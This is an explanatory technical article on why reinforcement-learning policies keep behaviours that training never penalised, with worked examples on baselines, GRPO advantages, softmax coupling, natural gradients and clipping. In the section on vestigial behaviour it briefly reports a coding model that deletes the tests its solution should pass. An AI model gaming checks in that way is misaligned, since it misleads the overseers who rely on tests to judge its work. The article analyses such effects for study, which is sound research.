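# Why trained reinforcement learning policies keep behaviours that were never penalised

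## What it means for a behaviour never to be penalised

Reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number, and an update makes high-scoring actions more frequent. Programs trained this way often do more than the score requires. Game agents jitter, robots move limbs that play no part in the task, and language models write reasoning that their answers do not depend on. Similarly, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons repeated movements that had no effect on when their food arrived.

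In many cases, training never penalised the surplus. This common explanation for it explains less than it seems to, because a penalty can be missing for quite different reasons, and a behaviour can become less frequent without one.

### A button and an arm

Suppose, for example, that a simulated robot stands in front of a button. In each attempt, it either presses the button or fails to, and it either waves its free arm or keeps that arm still. Pressing the button earns 1 point, and nothing else affects the score.

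The robot's *policy* is the learned rule that gives each action a in each situation s a probability, written π(a | s). Suppose that at the start the robot presses in half of its attempts and waves in three out of ten, whether or not it presses. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, describes the usual way to compute the probabilities when the robot chooses among separate actions. A neural network computes a score for each action, called its *logit*, and the softmax formula turns the logits z into probabilities, π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b. Training changes the logits by adjusting the network.

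A *reward* is the number the robot receives for a single step, rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), which may depend on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. The *return* adds up the rewards from an attempt, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, and γ = 1 gives the plain sum. When an attempt lasts one step, as here, the return is just the 1 or the 0. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many attempts.

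The training algorithm compares the return G with a reference value called the *baseline*, which is usually the average return that the current policy obtains from the current situation s, b(s) = E[G | s]. For a robot that presses half the time, the baseline is 0.5. The *advantage* is the difference, A = G − b(s). A positive advantage makes the sampled action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

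| Attempt | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Press, wave | 1 | +0.5 |
| Press, arm still | 1 | +0.5 |
| No press, wave | 0 | −0.5 |
| No press, arm still | 0 | −0.5 |

The arm doesn't affect any number in the table. But an update can still strengthen or weaken the wave, because the advantage applies to the whole attempt, including the wave.

### Zero reward is not a penalty

A behaviour is penalised when it lowers the return, either through an explicit deduction from the reward or by making the outcome worse. A robot that waves and misses the button scores 0, but so does a robot that keeps still and misses it. Both score 0 because they didn't press the button, so the score did not penalise the wave.

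A reward of 0 doesn't always make an action less likely, either. With a baseline of 0, an attempt that earns 0 has an advantage of 0 and causes no change. With a baseline of 0.5, the same attempt has an advantage of −0.5. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the course, contains a proof that any quantity depending only on the situation can serve as the baseline without changing the average update. For example, suppose the policy is equally likely to press or not press. With a baseline of 0, only pressing causes an update, and each press raises the logit for pressing by half a step. With a baseline of 0.5, pressing and not pressing each raise that logit by a quarter of a step. The average is a quarter of a step per attempt in both cases, and the baseline mainly reduces the variation around it.

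Training can make an action less likely even if the action earns a positive reward. Suppose a half-press earns 0.4. While the robot's average return is 0.2, the half-press has an advantage of +0.2, and training strengthens it. Once the average has risen to 0.9, the advantage is −0.5, and training makes the half-press less likely, even though nobody has added a penalty for it to the reward. The half-press is now penalised in the sense that its outcome is worse than what the robot usually achieves.

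Language-model training often takes its baseline from a group of attempts. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) makes explicit. An appendix to *Shop-R1* (2025), a paper on training language models to simulate online shoppers, notes that scoring failure as a negative number instead of zero therefore changes nothing. Suppose two of four attempts succeed. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With rewards of 1 and −1, the mean is 0 and the standard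 deviation is 1, so the advantages are the same.

The equivalence holds when the reward has two levels, because changing the lower level then only shifts and rescales the rewards. It does not hold with partial credit. In a group that earns 1, 0.4 and 0, the half-press earns 0.4, slightly below the mean of 0.47, so training discourages it. If the failure earns −1 instead of 0, the mean drops to 0.13, and training encourages the half-press because its score is now above the mean.

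GRPO also supplies no push at all when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. The advantages in a group sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, so equal rewards make each advantage exactly zero. Prompts that the model always solves or never solves therefore contribute nothing. If the robot presses the button in every attempt, the group provides no information about the arm, however much the robot waves it.

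### Strengthening one action weakens others

The probabilities of the alternatives in a choice must sum to one. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that raising the probability of one action therefore lowers the probability of all the others. If the robot can do only one thing per step and must choose between pressing, waving and waiting, making pressing more likely makes both waving and waiting less likely. If the arm has a separate choice between waving and keeping still, making pressing more likely doesn't reduce waving in this way.

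An update that targets some actions can raise or lower the probability of another action as a side effect. *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) includes a derivation for a softmax policy in which an update raises the logit of action b by a small amount η and lowers the logit of action a by the same amount. The probability of a third action v, whose logit does not move, changes by −η π(v)(π(b) − π(a)). With π(a) = 0.2, π(b) = 0.5, π(v) = 0.3 and η = 0.1, the probability of v falls by 0.009. If the probabilities of a and b are swapped, it rises by 0.009. In a real network the actions also share parameters, so an update aimed at one action can move the logits of others.

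When an update makes one action less likely, others must become more likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) examines training that uses only wrong answers. Its gradient analysis indicates that the probability taken from them goes to other plausible candidates that the model already favoured. Suppose the one-thing-at-a-time robot presses with probability 0.2, waves with 0.5 and waits with 0.3, and an update lowers only the logit for waiting, enough to reduce its probability by 0.1. Waving then gains about 0.07 and pressing about 0.03, although waving has never earned a point. Waving stays more likely until later samples of it lower its probability, which happens in this version of the task because the robot can't press while it waves.

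### Three reasons why a penalty may be missing

**The behaviour does not affect the return.** A behaviour is *reward-neutral* if the expected return is the same with or without it, like the wave in the first version of the example. An optimal policy can contain any amount of such behaviour. OpenAI notes that when several actions tie for the highest expected return, all of them are optimal and an optimal policy may pick among them at random.

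However, a small change to the task can remove this neutrality. If the robot has only one arm, waving delays the press by one step. With γ = 0.99, a prompt press returns 1 and a delayed press returns 0.99, so waving carries a penalty of 0.01 even though the reward function doesn't include one. With γ = 1 and no time limit, this penalty disappears.

Observers can also easily mistake a rewarded behaviour for a neutral one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that looked like an accident. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. Much of the increase came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage that personality tended to score outputs with creature words higher than outputs for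 the same tasks without them. The habit also grew in samples without the Nerdy prompt, where that reward did not apply. Somebody who looked only at ordinary conversations would have seen no reward for the habit, although training rewarded it in another context. Establishing that a behaviour is neutral therefore requires comparing returns with and without it across the contexts used in training.

A designer may dislike a behaviour that the reward doesn't penalise. For example, waving might wear out a robot's motor, but if the reward has no term for wear, the designer's dislike doesn't affect the policy update.

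In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), a policy acting as a simulated air traffic controller was trained for 2 million time steps. It earned reward for keeping an aircraft near the centreline of its route and for reaching the exit without straying, but issuing commands was not penalised. The policy issued one at almost every step, with a mean of 113 per episode over 100 episodes, and it frequently switched between left and right. This was a serious obstacle because the paper's method needed repeated bursts of the same command. Similarly, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, reports that a search agent spammed tool calls when it was trained without rewards for behaviour.

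Some of the 113 commands presumably kept the aircraft near the line, and those earned reward. A behaviour that designers dislike may have no effect on reward, or it may increase reward, in which case training will strengthen it.

**Training never samples the behaviour.** Suppose the robot could also press the button with its elbow, and its policy gives this a probability of 1 in 100,000 on each attempt. In a training run of 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that the robot never uses its elbow. In that case, no return follows an elbow press, so training provides no evidence for or against it. The same applies to anything the robot would do only in a room that training never included.

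Training can make a behaviour less likely even if the policy never tries it. *F-GRPO* (2026) analyses what happens to correct answers missing from a batch of samples when a checker rewards a language model for correct answers. When the batch is positive on balance, the baseline term lowers the probability of everything outside it. Normalisation lowers the probability of unsampled answers further when correct answers in the batch become more likely, and partly offsets the drop when wrong answers in the batch become less likely. The total probability of answering correctly can therefore rise while correct answers outside the batch become less likely.

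### Incidental and vestigial behaviour

Reward-neutral behaviour can arise in very different ways. Suppose the robot happened to wave during several of its first successful presses. Each success strengthened the whole attempt, including the wave, so the robot now waves often. The wave is *incidental* behaviour because it was reinforced without ever helping the robot succeed.

Suppose now that the robot is in a dark room with a lamp that responds to movement. Early in training it cannot find the button without light, so waving raises the return and training strengthens it for that reason. Later the network has learned where the button is, and the robot can press it in the dark but still waves. The waving is now *vestigial* behaviour, meaning that it once helped to earn reward and no longer does.

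The two robots may look identical at the end of training, when tying down either one's arm doesn't change its return. Only tests on earlier copies of their policies can tell them apart. In those copies, tying down the arm would have ruined the performance of the robot in the dark room but not affected the other robot.

The biological term comes from the essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, which applies it more broadly, to any reasoning pattern that may have accompanied high reward in training but serves no purpose for the model. In its clearest example, a coding model writes a long attempt at a genuine solution and then deletes the tests that the solution should have passed. This example is also vestigial in the narrower sense, though the essay's account of how the behaviour arose is openly speculative. The two histories give a behaviour different starting points, since a vestigial behaviour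 may have become nearly certain while it was still useful, whereas an incidental one has persisted only by chance.

The absence of a penalty does not determine whether a behaviour stays, grows or disappears. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) illustrates this with a small model, a classifier with several equally rewarded words for each correct answer. If training starts with an even split between those words and averages over every possible choice, the split does not change. If training instead samples one word and rewards it, that word becomes more likely and the equally rewarded alternatives become less likely, only because it was the one sampled.

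## What the average update does to behaviour that does not affect reward

The *expected update* is the average update over every possible choice, as in the small classifier just described, so it excludes sampling luck. For behaviour that does not affect reward, the expected update is often zero. Whether it is zero depends on how the policy stores its choices, even when the reward stays the same.

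### Deriving the update

Take a task that lasts one step, in which action a returns R(a). The expected return is J = Σ π(a) R(a). Training can change only the probabilities, so the gradient of J with respect to the policy's parameters is Σ R(a) ∇π(a). Since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a), this equals

∇J = E[R ∇log π(a)]

where the average runs over actions that the policy itself samples. An algorithm can therefore estimate the gradient by acting. It multiplies each return by ∇log π(a), the *score* of the sampled action, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely.

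*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) sets out the score for a softmax policy. When the policy samples action a with advantage A, an update with step size η changes the logit of a by η(1 − π(a))A and the logit of every other action o by −ηπ(o)A.

The score ∇log π(a) averages to zero when actions are sampled from π, because Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a), and the probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A baseline b therefore drops out of the average update, since E[b ∇log π(a)] is b times zero. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses the same identity in its proofs. It analyses how language models lose solution strategies under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker grades the final answer.

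### A choice with its own parameters

Now split the robot's action into a task part u (press or don't press) and an incidental part m (wave or keep still), and give each part its own parameters. Suppose that the return depends only on u and that the robot draws m independently. The expected update to the parameters behind m is then

E[(R − b) ∇log π(m | s)] = E[R − b] · E[∇log π(m | s)] = E[R − b] · 0 = 0.

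The baseline b can be any number that does not depend on m. The result also holds when m and u are not independent, for example if the robot waves more often when it presses. If we hold u fixed and average over m first, R − b is a constant and the scores of m still average to zero.

The terms cancel in the button example. The robot presses with probability 0.5 and waves with probability 0.3, so the score for the waving logit is 0.7 when it waves and −0.3 when it doesn't. Each push below is the advantage times the score.

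| Attempt | Probability | Push on waving, b = 0.5 | Push on waving, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, wave | 0.15 | +0.35 | +1.40 |
| Press, arm still | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| No press, wave | 0.15 | −0.35 | +0.70 |
| No press, arm still | 0.35 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

The average update would also be zero if the robot waved in 1% or 99% of attempts. It therefore neither weakens nor strengthens the habit, however often the robot waves.

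This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that pressing and waving share no parameters, although in a real network they usually do. The second is that the return is independent of m under the current policy, which is a stronger condition than requiring the scoring rule to ignore m.

An experiment shows what happens without that second condition. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to begin its answers to multiple-choice questions with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", each about half the time. As Alice, it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. As Bob, it did the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning to the A questions only, rewarding correct answers but not the name. The probability of "Alice" nevertheless rose to about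 1. Accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B questions, which differed only in the label, fell from 0.40 to 0. The name affected the expected return because the model's answer depended on the name it had just written.

### When whole responses share one softmax

Suppose instead that the policy has one logit for each of three complete responses: a correct answer with a fidget, a correct answer without one, and a wrong answer. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong answer gets 0. The baseline is the true mean return, 0.5.

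With this baseline, the expected change to each response's logit is the response's probability times its advantage times the step size (1 here). The table also shows a *natural gradient* step, a variant explained below.

| Response | Start | Expected logit step | After plain step | After natural step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with fidget | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.363 | 0.439 |
| Correct, without fidget | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.230 | 0.292 |
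| Wrong | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.406 | 0.269 |
| Fidget's share of correct answers | 0.60 | | 0.612 | 0.600 |

The plain step raises the fidget's share of correct answers even though the fidget adds no reward. Both correct responses have an advantage of +0.5, but the policy samples the fidgeting one more often, so the step raises its logit more.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, state this as a general result for GRPO. In their Theorem 4.3, y₁ and y₂ are two correct responses and y₁ is the more probable. The expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio is

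η · A⁺ · K · (π(y₁) − π(y₂))

where A⁺ is the advantage that all correct responses share and K is the number of responses sampled per prompt. For a single sample in the example this comes to 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.05, so the ratio between the two correct responses rises from 1.5 to about 1.58. A wider gap then produces a larger push at the same advantage.

The proof is less general than the statement. It assumes one independent logit per response, treats A⁺ as a constant although GRPO computes it from the sampled group, and omits the amount by which each sample lowers the logits of the other responses. That amount averages to zero when the baseline is the true mean, so the formula matches the example exactly. Lochab and colleagues also ran a small simulation with three correct outputs, and the probability ended up concentrated on the one the policy had favoured at the start.

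Barzdukas and colleagues prove a related result for a softmax mixture of fixed component policies that follows the exact gradient, without sampling. If two components tie for the highest reward and some other component earns less, the ratio of the larger of the two components' probabilities to the smaller keeps rising. Their Alice and Bob experiment doesn't test this, because the two names earned different rewards.

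The effect occurs only while the policy still gives some wrong answers, because once every response is correct, every advantage is zero and so is the expected update. Before then, if the policy in the example follows the expected gradient in small steps, the fidget's share of correct answers reaches about 0.69 when the error rate has fallen to 10%, 0.83 at 1% and 0.93 at 0.1%.

The average update can also suppress a harmless habit that nobody penalised, just because it began as the less common option. If the fidgeting answer starts at a probability of 0.20 and the plain one at 0.30, the fidgeting answer's share of their combined probability falls from 0.40 to 0.388 in one step.

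The effect of an update also depends on how the policy divides probability among individual responses. Suppose there are three different fidgeting responses, all correct, with a probability of 0.10 each, and the plain correct answer still has 0.20. Most correct responses then include a fidget, but each fidgeting response is rarer than the plain one, so one step lowers fidgeting's share of correct responses from 0.60 to 0.588. This limits what Theorem 4.3 can predict about a habit in a language model, because Lochab and colleagues let each y stand for a cluster of solutions with the same strategy, as if the cluster had a single logit.

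### Why the parametrisation matters

The same starting policy can be written as two choices. The model first picks a correct or a wrong answer, with probability 0.5 each, and if it picks a correct one, it fidgets with probability 0.6. If each choice has its own parameters, the earlier derivation applies and the expected update does not change the 0.6 probability. The probabilities, rewards and baseline are the same as in the three-response version, but the plain gradient produces a different expected update.

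This happens because the plain gradient measures the size of a step in parameters, and different parameters can give the same probabilities. The natural gradient instead measures a step by how much it changes the distribution. It multiplies the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which is the average of the score times its transpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the resulting direction doesn't depend on how the policy is parametrised.

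*When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) derives F = diag(π) − ππᵀ for a softmax over whole responses. The plain gradient is F times the vector of rewards, which is why the logit steps contain the factor π(y). Multiplying by the inverse of F (strictly a pseudo-inverse, since F has no ordinary one) removes this factor and leaves the rewards, up to a constant that does not affect the softmax. The update therefore multiplies each probability by exp(ηR) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the version for longer tasks, which replaces R with Q, the expected return from taking an action. If two actions have equal Q, the update multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so their ratio stays the same.

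The choice of gradient also explains a disagreement about GRPO. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude that GRPO preserves the relative probabilities of correct solutions on average, so that only random drift changes them. Lochab and colleagues conclude that the average update itself widens the gaps between them. Both analyses give all correct responses the same advantage, but Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model training as a flow in the geometry of the natural gradient, while Lochab and colleagues use plain gradient steps on response logits.

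A real language model fits neither account exactly. It has no separate logit for each response, and it doesn't take exact natural gradient steps. It chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a softmax at every position. If its logits could move independently at each position, the example would apply at each one. On average, the more common of two equally good tokens would gain on the other if they also competed with a worse token, but not if they competed only with each other. So if a model's most common phrasing became more dominant in training, it may have received no more reward than the alternatives, and the increase alone doesn't show whether the average update or chance caused it.

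### A baseline that is too low

The baseline has no effect on the expected update, but it determines the direction of individual updates. With b = −1, the robot that misses the button has an advantage of +1, so training makes the miss more likely, along with whatever the arm was doing. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this *committal behaviour* in *Beyond variance reduction*. The policy becomes more likely to repeat what it has just done, and each repetition strengthens the behaviour further.

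Their simplest demonstration is a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two levers, or arms. The better arm always pays 1 and the worse arm always pays 0. The policy learns by natural gradient with a baseline of b = −1. When it is equally likely to pick either arm, sampling the better arm moves its one parameter four step sizes towards that arm, and sampling the worse arm moves it two step sizes the other way. The average update is one step size in the right direction, whatever the baseline or the probability of picking each arm. Yet in 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the worse arm for three increasing step sizes. In these runs, repeated early picks of the worse arm made the better arm so improbable that the policy stopped sampling it.

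In this task, any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 removes the problem, because the worse arm then has a negative advantage and both possible updates shift the policy towards the better arm.

Two baselines can lead a policy to different actions even when their updates are equally noisy, although practitioners mainly use baselines to reduce noise. Chung and colleagues tested this on a bandit with three arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0. They shifted the minimum-variance baseline up or down by 0.5, which produces the same variance in both cases. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best arm, whereas all 15 with the higher one reached the best arm. All runs also reached the best arm when the baseline was the policy's current mean return.

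Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, study how quickly the probability of an action approaches 1 if the policy samples that action every time. Under plain softmax policy gradient, the total probability of all other actions shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t after t samples, while under the natural gradient without a baseline it shrinks exponentially.

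Whether the policy can repeat one action forever depends on how fast the probability of choosing any other action shrinks. If that probability is 1/(t + 1) at step t, the chance of choosing the same action n times in a row is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. If it starts at one half and halves at each step, there is about a 29% chance that the policy never chooses another action. Mei and colleagues conclude that plain softmax policy gradient can't sample only one suboptimal action forever, but the natural gradient can. They assume noise-free positive rewards and, for the main results, a single situation.

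The natural gradient thus keeps the fidget's share constant on average, but it is more likely to make a chance outcome permanent when it learns from samples. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the current mean return as a baseline fixes this if the step size is suitably controlled, and the policy then reaches the best action with probability 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so the improvement comes from less aggressive updates.

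These theory papers predate 2025, and their proofs concern policies that store a separate number for each action. The proofs are also about actions that earn less than the best one, whereas a policy that always fidgets and always succeeds never samples a suboptimal action. Mei and colleagues assume that a single action is best, so their result doesn't show that training would remove a habit that has no effect on reward.

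A low baseline matters even for a habit that does not affect reward. Once the robot presses the button every time, an accurate baseline stops all updates to the arm. With a baseline of 0, each success has an advantage of +1, so training continues to strengthen whatever the arm did in that attempt. These updates still average to zero when the arm has its own parameters, but each one can shift the arm's behaviour at random.

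### Does an unstable value estimate cause collapse?

The post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes mode collapse to the advantage itself. In its example, a language model completes "We had a" with "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The baseline is a learned estimate of the mean return. It starts at 0 and has a learning rate of 1, so after each attempt it equals the last reward.

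"Wedding" comes first, with an advantage of +1, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The estimate is now 1, so "party" has an advantage of −0.5 and becomes less likely. The estimate then drops to 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of +0.5. The cycle repeats, and the logit for "wedding" grows without limit. The post's objection is that one modest difference in reward should not cause endless updates.

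Several commenters blamed the learning rate of the value estimate or a lack of exploration, and said the definition of the advantage is sound. Rerunning the example with an accurate baseline tests the learning-rate explanation. When both words have probability 0.5, the true mean return is 0.75. "Wedding" then has an advantage of +0.25 and "party" −0.25, so under the post's update rule the gap between their logits grows by 0.25 on every attempt. With the unstable estimate, the gap grows by 0.5 when the word differs from the previous one and by 0 when it repeats. This also averages 0.25, so the oscillation adds noise but hardly changes the trend.

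The commenters are therefore right that the oscillation doesn't cause the collapse in this example, but an accurate baseline doesn't prevent it either. The probability of "wedding" still approaches 1, ever more slowly, because "wedding" gets a higher reward than "party" and the policy is trained to maximise expected return.

If both words in the example earn 1, the choice between them does not affect reward. With an accurate baseline, every advantage is then zero and the policy does not change. With the post's estimate, the first word sampled gains one logit, which raises its probability to 0.73, and the updates then stop. A slower estimate has a larger effect. If it closes a tenth of the remaining gap after each attempt, the advantages start at 1 and shrink by a tenth each time, so they add up to 10 logits, which go to whichever words the policy happens to sample early on. A poor value estimate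 can therefore entrench a chance preference early in training, but it does not keep strengthening that preference indefinitely.

The post proposes subtracting an estimate for the specific action taken, so that each action receives only a limited total boost. "Wedding" would then settle at about 62%. In the tied version, both words would eventually gain the same amount and return to their original ratio. The method had mixed results when tested on a small transformer playing a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. A standard policy gradient method (PPO) quickly learned the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperation and defection. The modified method avoided collapse, but its results varied between trials and its policy tended to drift towards random play. One of the two contributors reports in a footnote that later evidence made him think reinforcement learning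 from human feedback was less responsible for collapse in language models than he had believed.

### Ties between estimated values

A *value-based* learner, such as one that uses Q-learning, has no policy parameters. It stores an estimate of the return that each action leads to and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. This rule does not preserve the ratio between the probabilities of equally good actions. Suppose pressing with a wave and pressing without one both have a true value of 1, but the estimates are 1.003 and 0.998. The robot then waves whenever it follows its estimates, although the difference between them is only estimation error.

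Further experience may not correct the mistake. Each wave brings the estimated value of waving closer to 1.000, which is still above the 0.998 estimated for keeping still, and the robot learns nothing new about keeping still. The habit can persist because the robot underestimates the value of keeping still. If the robot sometimes acts at random, it will correct that estimate too. Both estimates then hover around 1, and noise may switch the preferred action back and forth, which an observer would see as jitter.

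This noise can also hide a small penalty, such as the 0.01 that the one-armed robot loses for waving on each successful press. If the robot succeeds in half of its attempts, its average return is 0.5 without waving and 0.495 with it. The return of a single attempt has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the robot needs roughly 20,000 attempts of each kind before the standard error of the measured difference falls to 0.005, the size of the true difference. With fewer attempts, estimation error influences the choice at least as much as the penalty does.

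A learner that converts its estimates into probabilities is less sensitive to small differences between them. If it applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 to estimates of 1.003 for waving and 0.998 for not waving, it waves in about 51% of attempts.

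## How chance and shared credit strengthen or erase incidental behaviour

A reward for a whole attempt does not show which steps earned it. If a search agent looks up the same fact twice and then answers correctly, it earns the same reward as if it had looked it up once. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that GRPO gives every token of an answer the advantage of the whole answer. The redundant second search therefore gets as much credit as the first.

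Shared credit applies to failures as well as successes, but a common explanation of surplus behaviour covers only the successes. According to this explanation, training strengthens everything that accompanied a success, so useless steps turn into habits. The spandrel hypothesis about leftover reasoning text in language models starts from the same idea.

### Failures carry the habit too

If the agent repeats its search as often in failures as in successes, the strengthening and weakening cancel on average, as they did for the waving robot. Someone who reads only the successful transcripts will miss the weakening.

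GRPO's normalisation doesn't change this result, because the group's mean and standard deviation depend only on the rewards, which the extra search doesn't affect. Normalisation does change the size of individual pushes. In a group with n⁺ successes and n⁻ failures, each success has an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺). *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) examines this formula. In a group of 16 with eight successes, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, and each failure has an advantage of −0.26. Any behaviour that happens to accompany a rare success therefore gets a large push, so chance matters most on prompts that the model seldom solves.

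Wang and colleagues argue that these large advantages teach models to guess, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a reasoned answer. They extend the argument to search agents that reach the right answer through redundant searches. But equal credit for successes doesn't by itself make guessing more rewarding on average. If a model guesses on a four-option question half the time and reasons the other half, and guessing succeeds 25% of the time and reasoning 70%, the mean reward is 0.475. A guess then averages 0.225 below the mean, so training discourages guessing. If reasoning succeeds only 10% of the time, a guess averages 0.075 above the mean, and training encourages guessing because it gets more reward than reasoning.

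The proposed remedy gives every success an advantage of the same size, whatever the mix of successes and failures in its group. With a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, it raised average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.2% under GRPO to 36.6%. All tokens in an answer still share one advantage under this method, so the gain doesn't show that sharing credit within an answer was harmful.

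### Larger batches leave less to chance

The cancellation holds on average, but a single batch can contain more successes with the habit than failures with it. In the button example, one attempt's push on the waving logit has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.23. Averaging over a batch of B attempts divides that standard deviation by √B.

The table shows how far these random pushes can shift the robot's tendency to wave after 1,000 updates. It assumes a step size of 1, a robot that keeps succeeding in half its attempts, and noise that stays at its starting level. The last column gives the range within one standard deviation of the starting logit.

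| Batch size | Noise in one update | Noise after 1,000 updates | Waving, from a start of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.057 | 1.81 | 7% to 72% |
| 64 | 0.029 | 0.91 | 15% to 51% |
| 1,024 | 0.007 | 0.23 | 25% to 35% |

So shared credit can produce a habit in some runs and remove it in others, and it does so much less with large batches.

*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes agents for a skating game with two teams of three. The whole team received a reward when any member made progress towards scoring, and a penalty when the other team did, so an agent's reward often depended on events it had no part in. The developers called the resulting risk "superstition", which resembles what Skinner called adventitious reinforcement in animals, and they increased the batch size to prevent it.

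That remedy makes statistical sense, since a teammate's goal adds noise to the reward of an agent that was jumping elsewhere in the arena. But the report covers it in one sentence and gives no batch sizes or comparison between small and large batches, so it is weak evidence for how much the change helped.

Iskander and colleagues credit a second measure more strongly. Some actions were impossible at certain moments, for instance because a move was still recharging. Choosing one had no effect, but the choice could still receive credit for whatever the team achieved next. The developers masked these actions so agents could not choose them at those moments. Before masking, training was unstable, and with penalties switched on it eventually produced agents that did not act at all. Masking works regardless of batch size, but only for actions that the designer can identify in advance as useless.

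A larger batch also helps less if the developer raises the learning rate to match. Quadrupling the batch while keeping the same learning rate and number of updates halves the accumulated noise. If the developer also quadruples the learning rate and trains on the original total number of attempts, the accumulated noise stays the same as before.

### What breaks the cancellation

For a choice that doesn't affect the return, the average push in a given situation is a product of two averages:

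E[A] · E[w ∇log π(m)]

Here m is the incidental choice, such as whether to repeat a search, and w is any extra weight that the algorithm gives the sample. If the samples are fresh and w is constant, the second average is zero. The first is also zero at the start of a GRPO answer, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. It need not be zero partway through, because most continuations fail after a serious mistake, which makes the average advantage from that point on negative. Anything that makes the second average nonzero can then produce a systematic push on the incidental choice.

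Training algorithms often reuse a batch of samples for several updates, so the samples become stale as the policy changes. If the robot waved in 30% of the stored attempts but now waves with probability 0.4, the average score for waving is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.4 = −0.10 instead of zero. Multiplying this by an average advantage of −0.5 gives a push of 0.05 towards waving, while an average advantage of +0.5 gives an equal push away from it. Algorithms correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, which returns the average score to zero.

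In the version of GRPO that Wang and colleagues write out, the update divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. For example, a model that has already made a fatal mistake will have an advantage of −1 whatever it does next. If it stops at 100 tokens, the choice to stop receives −0.01. If it adds filler up to 200 tokens, the choice to continue receives −0.005. When the model does each half the time, the average push on the filler logit is +0.00125, whereas it would be zero without the division.

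The effect reverses when the answer is likely to succeed. With an advantage of +1, stopping receives +0.01 and filler only +0.005, so training favours the short answer. Dividing by length therefore encourages padding where the model is likely to fail and brevity where it is likely to succeed. The net effect on a general habit depends on how often each situation arises.

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, removes the division by length. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods with the 0.5B model and found an average accuracy of 34.23% for Dr. GRPO and 34.24% for GRPO. Accuracy doesn't measure length, so this result doesn't show whether the change reduced padding in wrong answers. Not every implementation of GRPO divides by length. The objective in the paper by Chen and colleagues sums over the tokens instead.

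GRPO uses **clipping** to keep updates small. With the usual setting of 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and the incentive to lower it once it falls below 0.8 times that value. A token that started at 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before it reaches the upper limit, but one that started at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token that started above 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, because its probability cannot exceed 1.

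Clipping can break the cancellation even when the average advantage is zero, because it removes some updates according to the sign of their advantage. For example, if an incidental choice starts with a probability of 0.10, the clipping limits might be 0.08 and 0.12. Several updates on the same batch then raise its probability to 0.125. If its advantages are equally often +1 and −1, clipping removes the positive updates and leaves the negative ones, which push the probability back down. If the probability instead falls below 0.08, clipping removes the negative updates and the positive ones push it back up. In this example, clipping keeps the habit near its old frequency within each batch. Whether it favours common behaviour over a whole training run depends on how often each limit applies, and the experiments with random rewards described below provide some evidence on that.

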